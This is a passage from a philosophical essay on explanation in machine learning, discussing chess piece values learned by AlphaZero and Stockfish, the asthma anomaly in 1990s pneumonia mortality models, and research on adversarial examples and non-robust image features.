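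*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) divides machine learning into the system in the world, the data people sample from it, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes the function, and the procedure that trains the model. An explanation uses facts about some of these parts to account for facts about others. In the chain about the knight, we explain an output by the model, the model by the training procedure and the data, and the data by the game.

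AlphaZero generated its training data by playing against itself, so explaining why material correlated with winning in those games involves earlier versions of the network as well as chess. The games used to train the network at step 32,000 came from slightly earlier versions, which were trained on games played by still earlier ones. DeepMind updated the network that played the games every 1,000 steps, so this chain goes back about thirty generations and ends with random weights and random games.

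The regress is benign, since each generation's games help to explain the next generation's weights whether or not we know where the games came from. But going back through the generations doesn't explain why the side with more material won more often. We can ask that again for players of each generation's strength.

This history does explain some of the network's habits. In the Ruy Lopez opening, White's third move brings a bishop out to attack a knight. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that started from different random seeds. In two of them, the trained network gave about 90 per cent of its probability to a knight move as Black's reply. The other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. Chess theory finds no major difference between the replies. All four runs had the same rules, so the rules can't explain why one run chose the knight move rather than the pawn move, and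 the explanation must lie in chance events during the run.

Piece values seem to be different. When the same researchers repeated their study of the network's activations on a second run, the chess concepts developed in much the same way, but that comparison didn't cover piece values. Human players provide better evidence. They settled on the conventional values long before AlphaZero, which had no human games to learn from, so neither could have copied the other. But they were playing the same game. If the rules are responsible for the values, changing the rules should change the values.

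### Pawns that move sideways

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues had already made this kind of change in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). They trained AlphaZero from scratch under ordinary rules and under nine altered sets of rules. For each set, they fitted a function like v̂ to the results of 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at about one second per move. Because they fitted it to the results rather than to the network's predictions, the method is closer to Kaufman's than to the later study of v, and the values describe the games more than the network.

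For ordinary chess they got 3.05 pawns for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. Three of the altered games gave these values:

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo: pawns may move one or two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
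| Pawn-sideways: pawns may also move one square sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

In pawn-sideways chess a knight moves as usual, but its value drops from about three pawns to less than two. Tomašev and colleagues attribute the drop to the pawns, which become stronger when they can move more freely. The table gives values in pawns, so a stronger pawn lowers the listed value of every other piece. The ratios between the other pieces barely change, which supports this explanation. A bishop is worth about 1.09 knights in ordinary chess and Torpedo and 1.10 in pawn-sideways, and a queen is worth between 3.1 and 3.3 knights in all three. The players also used the new moves often. Sideways moves made up 11.4 per cent of all moves in pawn-sideways chess, and a pawn promoted with a double step in 28.7 per cent of Torpedo games.

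Rooks are an exception. A rook is worth 1.85 knights in ordinary chess but only 1.59 in Torpedo and 1.66 in pawn-sideways. Stronger pawns change the unit of measurement, but that change can't explain the drop, because the unit cancels when we divide the rook's value by the knight's. Part of the drop may occur because the rook value from the ordinary games, 5.63, is a little too high. It is higher than in any of the nine altered versions and above the 4.5 to 5.5 that other systems give a rook.

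The smaller differences are harder to interpret without margins of error. In another version, pawns can never move two squares, which should make them weaker and the other pieces worth more pawns. The queen rises slightly, to 9.62, but the knight, bishop and rook all fall. In the version where stalemate is a win, a player with an extra pawn can win some endings that would otherwise be draws. This would raise the value of a pawn and could explain why all four values fall. But the knight's drop from 3.05 to 2.95 is the same size as its drop in the version with slower pawns, so it is weak evidence for that explanation. The evidence from pawn-sideways and Torpedo is much stronger because the changes are large. Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as a gold standard.

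Still, the large changes help show how much the knight's value depends on pawns being unable to move sideways. A fit to ordinary games can't show this, however many games it uses, because ordinary pawns never move sideways. To explain why a knight is worth three pawns rather than two, we can now compare ordinary chess with a real variant in which pawns can move sideways and a knight is worth a little less than two. The difference between the games is the pawn rule, so the comparison meets Lipton's condition. It also gives the surprising answer that the knight's value, which looked like a fact about knights, is explained by how pawns move.

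In the game of counters, a short proof connected the change in the rules to the change in the results. For chess we have only the two sets of results and a plausible explanation based on mobility, and nobody can derive 1.8 from the rule. Each rule change also comes with a newly trained player that has its own style. We can still use the comparison to measure a rule's total effect on good play, but we can't say how much of that effect comes from the pawn's new move and how much from the different positions that players then aim for.

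### A rook for less than four pawns

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, also scores positions with a neural network. It reports its scores in centipawns, which are meant to be hundredths of a pawn. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, measured the value of a piece x in a position P by taking it off the board and asking Stockfish 17 for a new score:

v = E(P) − E(P without x)

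Here E is the engine's score. The calculation covered more than 12 million pieces in about 530,000 positions from grandmaster games. It avoids one weakness of a regression because everything else on the board stays the same. A piece's value can also vary by position, so a bishop on an open diagonal can be worth far more than one stuck behind pawns.

To get general values, they divided the median for each type of piece by the median for a pawn. A knight was worth 3.29 pawns and a bishop 3.54, close to the values Kaufman now recommends. But a rook was worth only 3.77 and a queen 5.14, which is less than two knights. A player who relied on these values would trade a queen for two knights and lose many games.

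Tang and colleagues suggest that the low values for rooks come from the scale of Stockfish's score, rather than from engines discovering that rooks are overrated. Since version 15.1, they say, Stockfish's developers have calibrated the score to the chances of a win, draw or loss instead of a count of material. A player who has lost a knight for nothing is already likely to lose. Losing a queen instead is worse, but it can't raise the chance of losing much further, because that chance can't exceed 100%.

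Another study of Stockfish provides a way to see how large this effect could be. Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, converts a score of s centipawns into a chance of winning with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.00368s)), which follows a convention on Lichess. Suppose that the beginner's values are exactly right and that a player in a level position gains one piece:

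| Piece gained | Value in pawns | Rise in winning chance | Rise compared with a pawn's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 9.1 points | 1 |
| Knight | 3 | 25.1 points | 2.8 |
| Rook | 5 | 36.3 points | 4.0 |
| Queen | 9 | 46.5 points | 5.1 |

The values for the rook and queen are close to the puzzling ones, although nothing about the pieces has changed. This is partly luck, because Stockfish reports centipawns, not the probabilities in this table. The explanation also requires the calibration to be nonlinear. If the calibration multiplied every score by the same number, that number would cancel when we divide by the value of a pawn, and a rook would still be worth five pawns.

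Tang and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, but their data could test it. If the scale bends in this way, a rook should look more valuable when its owner is somewhat ahead, because losing it then takes the player through the middle of the scale, where the chances change fastest. By the formula above, a rook is worth about 5.3 pawns to a player who is two and a half pawns ahead. The pawn values are already one sign that the scale no longer matches material. The median was 147 centipawns for a white pawn and 160 for a black one, although a centipawn is nominally a hundredth of a pawn.

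Another problem with removing pieces one at a time, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge, is that a piece's value depends on which others are present. In an example of Spinnato's, White has two rooks against a queen, and the engine gives each side a 50 per cent chance. Removing the queen raises White's chance by about 50 points, but removing one rook lowers it by only about 22, although the two rooks together balance the queen. Spinnato therefore uses SHAP, which averages a piece's contribution over all the orders in which the pieces could go onto an empty board. Each rook then contributes 28 points, and together they match the queen's 56. Both figures for the rook are correct, but the first measures the effect of removing it from this position, while the second measures its average contribution across all those orders.

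If the hypothesis is right, a rook is worth only 3.77 pawns in Stockfish because of how the engine reports its evaluations. Asking why again would lead to the developers' reasons for preferring winning chances, not to the way rooks move. The value obtained from AlphaZero's games was 5.63 pawns under the same rules, so the rules can't explain the difference.

### Can a network's output have an explanation?

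Philosophers disagree about whether the standard accounts of explanation apply to neural networks, even though all these answers look like explanations. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that four accounts do: Hempel's deductive-nomological and inductive-statistical forms, Salmon's later causal-mechanical account, and a newer mechanist account, in which we explain something by showing how parts and their activities regularly produce it.

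According to Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, Erasmus et al. rely on the principle that complexity can't stop something from being an explanation. If a fact follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred narrower laws that together imply the first. The longer deduction may be harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. They conclude that we can explain how a network classifies an image by listing the image's input values, all the network's weights and connections, and the rule that the most probable class becomes the output. If this is right, a printout of the arithmetic explains why AlphaZero gives a position the score it does, and the chain of why-questions about that score can stop there, even if nobody could read the printout in a lifetime.

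Páez rejects all four applications. He objects to the deductive one because a long series of non-linear steps leaves no intelligible connection between the input features and the weights. He adds that an explanation has to be true, but nobody can verify which weights produced the output, because many different settings can perform equally well. He also thinks a list of weights only summarizes particular facts, and Hempel did not count such a summary as a law.

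The objection about verification seems too strong for AlphaZero. If many sets of weights fit equally well, we can't work out the right set from the network's behaviour. But DeepMind doesn't need to, because it saved the weights, and McGrath and colleagues examined what the network computed in every layer. The objection applies better to a company's private model that outsiders can only query. The complaint that the connections are unintelligible is true, but Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher can accept it, since they never claimed that a complex explanation would be a good one.

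Páez's argument about laws is stronger. A defender of the DN model could count the weights as particular facts, as Hempel would the temperature of Dewey's glasses, rather than as laws. But then the only general premises left are the rules of arithmetic and the rule for choosing an output, and none of these is a law of nature. The result is a mathematical proof of the score rather than a DN explanation, as we would expect from Buijsman's view of learned models.

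The inductive-statistical form does worse. A reliable network for recognising cats will very probably label a cat correctly, but its reliability doesn't explain how it recognised this particular cat. Páez says that Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher change the question here and explain the network's general accuracy by its training. Why the network is generally accurate is a good question, and close to the one about AlphaZero's piece values. Páez fairly objects that they don't show how details of the training could serve as statistical laws.

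Páez agrees with Buijsman that a network is mathematical, and concludes that talk of signals passing between its nodes is only an analogy. The computer's circuits do have causes and effects, but he thinks there is no way to match them to the calculation. That claim is hard to accept as it stands, because chips add correctly only because their designers matched circuits to sums. He is right, though, that different runs of the same program can use different parts of the same machine.

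Páez prefers to ask whether people understand a system well enough to use it, rather than whether they have an explanation of it. On the view he favours, understanding something largely means being able to say correctly what would happen if things were different. The rough function v̂ then gives people more understanding than the complete printout, because a person who knows its five weights can estimate how losing a knight would change AlphaZero's score. A chain of questions could stop once the person asking can do what they wanted to do, but that depends heavily on the task. For example, someone who has learned that a rook is worth 3.77 pawns may predict Stockfish's scores quite well and still make terrible exchanges when playing.

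Räz keeps the word "explanation" and thinks an explanation needs both facts and someone who could grasp them, at least with training. The entire history of an output, including the model, the training and all the data, contains every relevant fact, but he denies that it is an explanation because it is too large for anyone to grasp. Leaving things out makes it easier to grasp but usually distorts the facts a little, so the two requirements conflict. For AlphaZero, the printout provides the facts and v̂ is something a person can grasp, but neither fully meets both requirements.

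Räz also thinks that people may in principle question any part of a machine learning system. A bank customer who asks why she didn't get a loan may learn which change to her application would have reversed the decision. That answer takes the model for granted, and she may want to know why the bank used that model rather than another. So Räz would let a chain of why-questions stop when it has answered the question someone asked, but people could still go on to question the model, the data or the training. Explaining why the rook's value differs between AlphaZero and Stockfish requires this freedom, because the answer lies in how people measured the values, which anyone comparing two positions on one engine would take for granted.

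Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute, leads to a narrower view. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed a definition of the field in 2025 in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Under their definition, explanations must be about the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, describe step by step how causes lead to effects, and be refutable by tests. They think that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so they would disagree with Páez's view that causal talk about networks is only an analogy.

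By this standard, v̂ and the table of values under altered rules aren't mechanistic explanations, because they don't describe any step inside the network. The training history isn't one either, although it may explain how the mechanism developed. A chain of mechanistic why-questions would stop at the parts of the network that turn an extra knight into a higher v, and why extra knights win games would be a separate question.

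To show that they had found those parts, researchers would have to alter them and see whether v changed as expected. McGrath and colleagues explain why this is difficult in chess. Suppose a queen can't move because it is shielding its king, and an enemy piece can capture it. If we change the position so that nothing can capture the queen, we may also put the king in check, and many other features will change too. Researchers can instead change the network's activations directly. But this may put the network into a state unlike any it reached in training, so its later calculations may make no sense.

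## Asthma and the risk of dying of pneumonia

The rules of chess stay fixed, but doctors can change the conditions that gave a feature its weight, and may do so by following the evaluator's advice. This nearly happened in the 1990s, when researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University fitted several kinds of model to hospital records to predict each pneumonia patient's chance of dying. They wanted to find out which patients doctors could safely treat at home.

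*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one of the methods produced rules that people could read, including one that gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. This was surprising because asthma ought to make pneumonia more dangerous. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this treatment lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A doctor who trusted the rule might have sent such patients home without the intensive care they needed.

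Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but nobody could interpret them, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. Removing asthma from the data would have fixed that problem, but the researchers worried more about similar patterns they had not noticed. There might have been one for pregnant women, for example, if they had also received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore went ahead only with models they could understand, such as logistic regression, which also gave asthma a negative weight that they could correct by hand.

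### What the records could test

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the records of 14,199 adults who entered 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. About 11 per cent of them died. Clinicians chose 46 features, including age, asthma, breathing rate and blood tests. The researchers fitted eight models to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the 30 per cent of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5 per cent died.

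The rule-learning method did well too. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) report in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that their clinicians wanted about 99 per cent of the patients rated "low risk" to survive. To achieve this, the researchers weighted a death in the low-risk group 30 times as heavily as a survivor in the high-risk group. The resulting rules put 1,521 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died.

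These tests could not reveal the problem with asthma, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the patients used for fitting. Every patient in the database was in hospital, so to use the predictions for sending people home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They state this assumption openly, as do Ambrosino and colleagues. If the intensive-care explanation is right, asthmatics are a counterexample to the assumption. A trial that sent patients home at random would have tested it, but Cooper and colleagues thought such a trial would be unethical. They suggested giving the model's advice to a random selection of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

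The intensive-care explanation has had much less testing than the models. None of the 46 features records whether a patient went to intensive care, so the models' data can't confirm the explanation. Caruana and colleagues state it as a fact and cite no study. They also say that asthmatics have a much higher risk outside hospital, which nobody could learn from a database of hospital patients. Both claims may well be medically sound. But the two papers from the 1990s don't mention the asthma rule, although both list asthma as a variable. The story therefore rests on an account published two decades later, though Caruana did work on the original study.

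Other explanations would produce the same negative weight. Doctors may have admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia as a precaution, in which case more of them would have survived even with ordinary treatment. The models account for many signs of severity, but probably not all. Asthmatics may also have sought help sooner. Finally, the database treated anything missing from a patient's notes as normal, so an asthmatic who arrived too ill to give a history could count as having no asthma, and such patients often die. Comparing the 78 hospitals could help to choose among these explanations. If intensive care is the reason, asthma should look less protective in hospitals that sent fewer asthmatics to intensive care.

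In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to the same patients. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

log odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here b is a constant and each curve f can take whatever shape fits the data. The model has 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs, and a doctor can look at a graph of each one. Given a patient who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for logistic regression. Its asthma term again lowers the predicted risk, so the pattern doesn't depend on one method of fitting. But this is not new evidence about the cause, because the patients are the same.

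Several other terms also seem to reflect what doctors did. Patients without a recorded value for blood urea, a test of kidney function, had a lower risk, presumably because doctors did not order the test for people who looked healthy. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also predicted a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients received earlier or more aggressive care, and would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

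They suggest repairing the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it is easy, but to redraw it, someone has to decide how much asthma would raise the risk without the special care, and the records don't contain that number. If the pattern holds among the test patients, deleting the term will make the predictions for them slightly less accurate, even though it makes the model safer to use for admissions.

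The Pittsburgh group returned to pneumonia in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), and stressed the importance of the highest possible predictive performance. In a talk that drew on the pneumonia study, Caruana (2017) said that even a very accurate model fitted to the records of a million patients would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

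### Ninety per cent in intensive care

An invented example shows how a dangerous condition can look protective. Suppose that without intensive care, pneumonia kills 20 per cent of asthmatics and 12 per cent of other patients. Intensive care cuts each risk by two thirds. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous, so they send 90 per cent of asthmatics to intensive care but only 20 per cent of the others.

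| | Risk without intensive care | Risk with intensive care | Share who receive it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 6.7% | 90% | 8.0% |
| No asthma | 12% | 4% | 20% | 10.4% |

For asthmatics the overall death rate is 0.9 × 6.7 + 0.1 × 20 = 8.0, and for the others it is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.4. Asthmatics are more likely to die than other patients who get the same treatment, but less likely to die overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

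A logistic regression with asthma as its only feature would give it a weight of about −0.29. If we add a column for intensive care, the weight on asthma rises to roughly 0.6. It changes sign because asthma makes pneumonia worse but also gets the patient better treatment. The barometer's weight, by contrast, dropped to zero when we added air pressure, because the barometer has no effect on storms.

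The answer to the evaluator question is that asthmatics in the records died less often than other patients. The answer to the world question also includes the doctors, who made asthma look safe in the records because they believed it was dangerous and acted on that belief.

### Tracing what happened to the patient

After giving up on purely statistical explanation, Salmon proposed in 1984 that we explain an event by tracing the causal processes that led to it and their interactions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a causal process can carry a mark. If you scuff a baseball, the scuff stays on it as it flies. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because a distortion made to its shape at one spot doesn't travel with it. Two processes interact when they meet and both stay changed afterward, as when two cars collide and dent each other.

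Salmon distinguished the history that leads up to an event from the processes that make up the event. For an asthmatic who survives pneumonia, the history might include a doctor seeing asthma in the patient's notes and sending her to intensive care, where staff give her oxygen and drugs. The event is her recovery, which consists of changes in her lungs and blood. We learn far more from either part than from the statement that asthmatics tend to survive.

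But tracing processes does not show which of them mattered. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that a billiard cue can pass both momentum and a chalk mark to a ball, which carries both along. Only the momentum explains where the ball goes, but nothing in Salmon's account singles it out. Similarly, nurses in intensive care may give a patient oxygen, which can affect survival, and a wristband, which does not. Salmon conceded in 1997 that causal processes and statistical relevance explain an outcome only in combination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even the combination may not be enough, because different causal claims can imply the same statistics.

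Salmon's account also has difficulty with deaths caused by a lack of treatment. Suppose a doctor sends an asthmatic patient home, and the patient dies because nobody gives her oxygen. No process connects the oxygen she never received to her death, so on a literal reading of Salmon's account, the lack of oxygen does not explain why she died. The researchers were worried about this kind of death.

A full causal history would also be impossible to write down, since even a small container of gas has more molecules than anyone could follow. In 1981 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed treating the full history as an ideal explanatory text. This text would include every cause in the network behind an event, describe every mechanism in full and derive every law involved. Nobody has to produce it. On Railton's view, an answer to a why-question explains by giving some information about what the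 text contains.

On Railton's view, the regress of why-questions is harmless. "She went to intensive care" gives one part of the text, and someone who asks why intensive care helped is asking for another. The first part is still correct if nobody can supply the second. But some poor answers also give part of the text. "She had asthma" does, because her asthma is the reason the doctor sent her to intensive care. The answer is true, but a doctor who heard nothing else could draw a fatal conclusion from it. Railton can say that it gives very little of the text, but we still need a way to tell which part a person needs.

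### Parts that a field takes as basic

In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave an influential version of the newer mechanist account, which describes mechanisms as entities and their activities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), mechanists think a true causal claim can still fail to describe a mechanism. For example, a randomised trial may show that a drug helps people recover without showing how it works.

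The explanation "Intensive care saves asthmatics" is incomplete in the same way. A mechanist would add that pneumonia fills the lungs' air sacs with fluid, so less oxygen passes into the blood. Asthma narrows the airways, so less air reaches the sacs that still work. A ventilator can push in air with extra oxygen, which haemoglobin in the blood picks up. One can then ask why haemoglobin binds oxygen, and then why atoms form bonds at all.

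Machamer, Darden and Craver say that such descriptions "bottom out" in entities and activities that a field accepts as fundamental for its purposes. Molecular biologists usually stop at what molecules and ions do, and seldom go on to quantum physics. Other fields may stop elsewhere, and a field can move its stopping point when a new problem requires it.

Machamer, Darden and Craver have a good reply to the charge that a field's stopping point is mere convention, at least when the field stops at a correlation. A correlation is not an activity, so a field can't make it produce anything by agreeing to call it basic, though the field may choose where to stop describing the things that do produce an outcome. Suppose that people who build risk models count as a field and accept correlations in hospital records as basic. If the stopping point were mere convention, they could stop at the link between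 asthma and survival, just as biologists stop at chemical bonds, and go on to send asthmatics home.

The reply doesn't deal with fields that stop asking why too early, at something that is a real activity. Hospital managers might accept "intensive care saves asthmatics" as basic, and treating a patient is certainly an activity. Some mechanists want a stricter standard. In the 1950s Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley produced a model of how nerve cells fire. It included channels that open and close in the cell membrane but didn't specify the molecular mechanism that opens them. Craver therefore regards the model as only a sketch of a mechanism. His critics reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better, or at least no worse.

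Craver and David Kaplan have since looked for a standard for when a mechanistic explanation needs no more detail. It can't require every detail that makes a difference, because quantum-level differences can slightly alter what molecules do, and no biological explanation would then be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the possibility of stopping when broader facts screen off the finer ones. Once we know how much oxygen is reaching a patient's blood, knowing the forces between individual atoms barely helps us predict whether she will live. But in the invented hospital, asthma doesn't screen off treatment, because intensive care still changes an asthmatic patient's risk of dying from 20 per cent to 6.7.

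That difference would exist whatever the specialists had agreed to accept as basic. So I think it is only partly right to call the stopping point a convention. Specialists choose which outcome to explain, and a chemist who studies how tightly haemoglobin holds oxygen needs details that a doctor can ignore. Once they have chosen, how much a further detail matters depends on how the body works.

### When the treatment changes

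On Woodward's account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention changes C in a way that can affect E only through C, as when researchers decide at random who gets a drug. So the barometer's reading does not cause a storm, because moving the needle by hand would not change the chance of one.

A generalisation explains an outcome only if it stays true under at least some interventions on the cause it mentions and shows how the outcome would have differed if that cause had been different. It need not hold under every intervention. Hooke's law gives the force of a spring as F = −kX, where X is how far someone has stretched it and k measures its stiffness. If someone pulls too hard, the spring breaks and the law no longer applies, but within its range we can use the law to calculate the force any other stretch would have produced. Newton's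 law of gravitation explains a falling stone more deeply than Galileo's law does because we can use it to work out how the stone would have fallen under a wider range of conditions, including if the earth had been heavier.

The asthma correlation does better on this test than one might expect. Suppose someone could give asthma to a patient in the invented hospital, and the doctors reacted as they usually do. If asthmatics and other patients differ in no other relevant way, her risk of death would fall from 10.4 per cent to 8.0 per cent. Asthma would therefore lower her risk through the doctors' response. Caruana and colleagues say that the models "incorrectly learn that asthma lowers risk". That is fair as a comment on the disease itself, but in a hospital like this one, the disease and the doctors' response together would lower risk.

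However, a doctor deciding on admission can change only a patient's treatment, not whether the patient has asthma. The correlation holds only while the treatment policy stays roughly the same. If the hospital stopped all intensive care, 20 per cent of asthmatics and 12 per cent of other patients would die. Deaths per thousand asthmatics would rise from 80 to 200. Asthma would stop looking protective once the share of asthmatics in intensive care fell below 72 per cent.

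The doctor therefore needs to go beyond the correlation and compare the same patient's risk with and without intensive care. For an asthmatic, the risk is 6.7 per cent with intensive care and 20 per cent without. If she has one bed left, giving it to an asthmatic lowers that patient's risk by 13.3 percentage points, while giving it to another patient lowers the risk by 8. An evaluator that ranked patients by overall death rates would put the asthmatic second.

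"Intensive care cuts the risk by two thirds" answers her question, and it stays true in the example when the hospital changes who receives care. She can act on it without knowing how haemoglobin works. In a real hospital the claim would have limits, as Hooke's law does. The benefit might shrink if the unit became so crowded that nurses could not watch every patient. Knowing how intensive care helps would then let her judge which parts of the treatment a patient might do without.

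Cooper and colleagues planned models closer to what she needs. These would use records of patients treated at home as well as in hospital, and predict the outcome separately for each place of treatment. She could use them to answer the right kind of question, but would need to interpret the figures carefully. Doctors tend to keep the sickest patients in hospital, so a simple comparison could reverse the asthma problem and make hospital treatment look harmful.

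An insurer forecasting next year's deaths at the same hospital may need only the correlation. If the doctors keep to their policy and the patients are similar, about 8 per cent of the asthmatics will die. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related idea of Michael Strevens's, that scientists often put part of a causal story into a "framework", which they take for granted while they explain the rest. The insurer similarly takes the treatment policy for granted. He has good grounds for his forecast, although he can't explain why the asthmatics survive. But he needs to know if the hospital starts using an evaluator to decide whom to admit, because his forecast could then fail even if the disease and treatments stayed the same.

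## Image features that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Doctors could question the weight on asthma because they knew what asthma was. A network that labels photographs also relies on features, but many of them have no name, and people can look at a picture without noticing them.

Researchers came across such features by fooling networks. In the best-known case, described by Buckner (2020) in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, researchers changed a photograph of a panda by an amount nobody could see, and a network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Pictures altered like this are called adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the tiny changes alter features that really do predict the label. Many researchers had taken adversarial examples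 for malfunctions, perhaps caused by a network memorising chance patterns in its training pictures.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Suppose there are two labels, y = 1 for a cat and y = −1 for a dog. A feature f turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that over all the pictures it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature ρ-useful, for some positive number ρ, if

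E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over all the pictures that the data source could supply. If cats and dogs are equally common, this average equals the correlation coefficient between the feature and the label. The definition doesn't include a reason for the correlation, so a feature is statistically justified if people know only that it is useful.

A feature is robustly useful if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change δ to each picture:

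E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some positive γ

For example, suppose one feature measures how pointed the ears are, and is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. If permitted changes can move it by at most 0.1, its usefulness falls only from 1 to 0.9. Another feature measures a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, and averages 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs. If a permitted change can move it by 2, the adversary can reduce its usefulness from 0.3 to −1.7, and the pattern then indicates the wrong animal.

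Scaling makes the faint pattern easy to shift. Pictures vary a lot in their ears but hardly at all in this pattern, so putting both on the same scale magnifies the pattern. A change that looks tiny to us can be large compared with the pattern's natural variation. Ilyas and colleagues analyze a simplified case with two bell-shaped clouds of data. They show that, for a given total amount of variation, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction.

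Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether it is an ear or one of these patterns. Robust training instead alters each training picture in roughly the worst permitted way before the network learns from it, which discourages the use of fragile features. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the robust network labelled 90.8 per cent of new, unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent for the ordinary network. When an adversary altered the pictures, the robust network still got 70.9 per cent right and the ordinary one got none.

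### Cats labelled as deer

If fragile features really are useful, a network should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in four steps:

1. They trained a network on ordinary pictures.
2. They altered each training picture slightly so that this network would take it for a chosen class. For CIFAR-10, the limit on the change works out at less than 1 per cent of the brightness scale if it is spread evenly over the picture.
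3. They gave the altered picture the label of the chosen class.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and new labels, then tested it on ordinary pictures with their ordinary labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other, every class took the label of the next class on the list, so all the cats became "deer" and all the deer became "dogs". To a person, the second training set looks wrong from beginning to end. The new networks had these accuracies on ordinary pictures:

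| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other collection has larger pictures in nine groups of very uneven size, which makes its accuracies harder to compare with guessing. The dog group combines 118 of ImageNet's original categories and the frog group only three.

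The 43.7 per cent is the most striking result. A network that learned from what people can see would label cats as deer and get nearly every ordinary picture wrong. The faint changes must contain some pattern that also occurs in ordinary pictures of deer, and the new network must have learned it.

Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a robust network, one that is hard to fool, in the first step. The small changes should then carry much less information about the new label. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 25.2 per cent with random labels and 5.8 per cent with the next class's label.

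### The replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. One worry was that the altered pictures might contain weak traces of ordinary, robust features. For example, a network might learn from a slightly more catlike ear that a person wouldn't notice. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear model on the altered pictures using only features he could prove were robust. With random labels, the model reached 23.5 per cent, so part of the 63.3 per cent probably comes from such traces. (Goh compares his figure with 88 per cent, but that is the result for the other collection.) With the next class's label, it reached only 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so such traces do not explain the 43.7 per cent.

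Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) raises a problem with the definitions. If someone added a meaningless, fragile pattern to the ear feature, the sum could count as useful and non-robust even though only the ears predict anything. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definitions allow this but point out that the experiment rules it out. With such a feature, the small changes would flip only the meaningless part, so the new network would learn to connect cats' ears with "deer" and would fail on ordinary pictures.

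Another reply, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. Nakkiran altered pictures so that they fooled one network, while ten others trained from different random starting points still labelled them correctly. He then repeated the relabelling experiment. A new network trained on pictures with the usual kind of change labelled 33.2 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. A network trained on his pictures labelled 2.8 per cent correctly and gave 70.8 per cent the next class's name, as one would expect if it had learned from the visible animals.

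Nakkiran's changes exploit quirks of a single network. The patterns they add don't go with deer, so the world question, which asks why they do, rests on a false assumption. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such examples exist and say they never meant to deny it. They claim that fixing the quirks would not remove all adversarial examples, because others depend on features that help with ordinary pictures.

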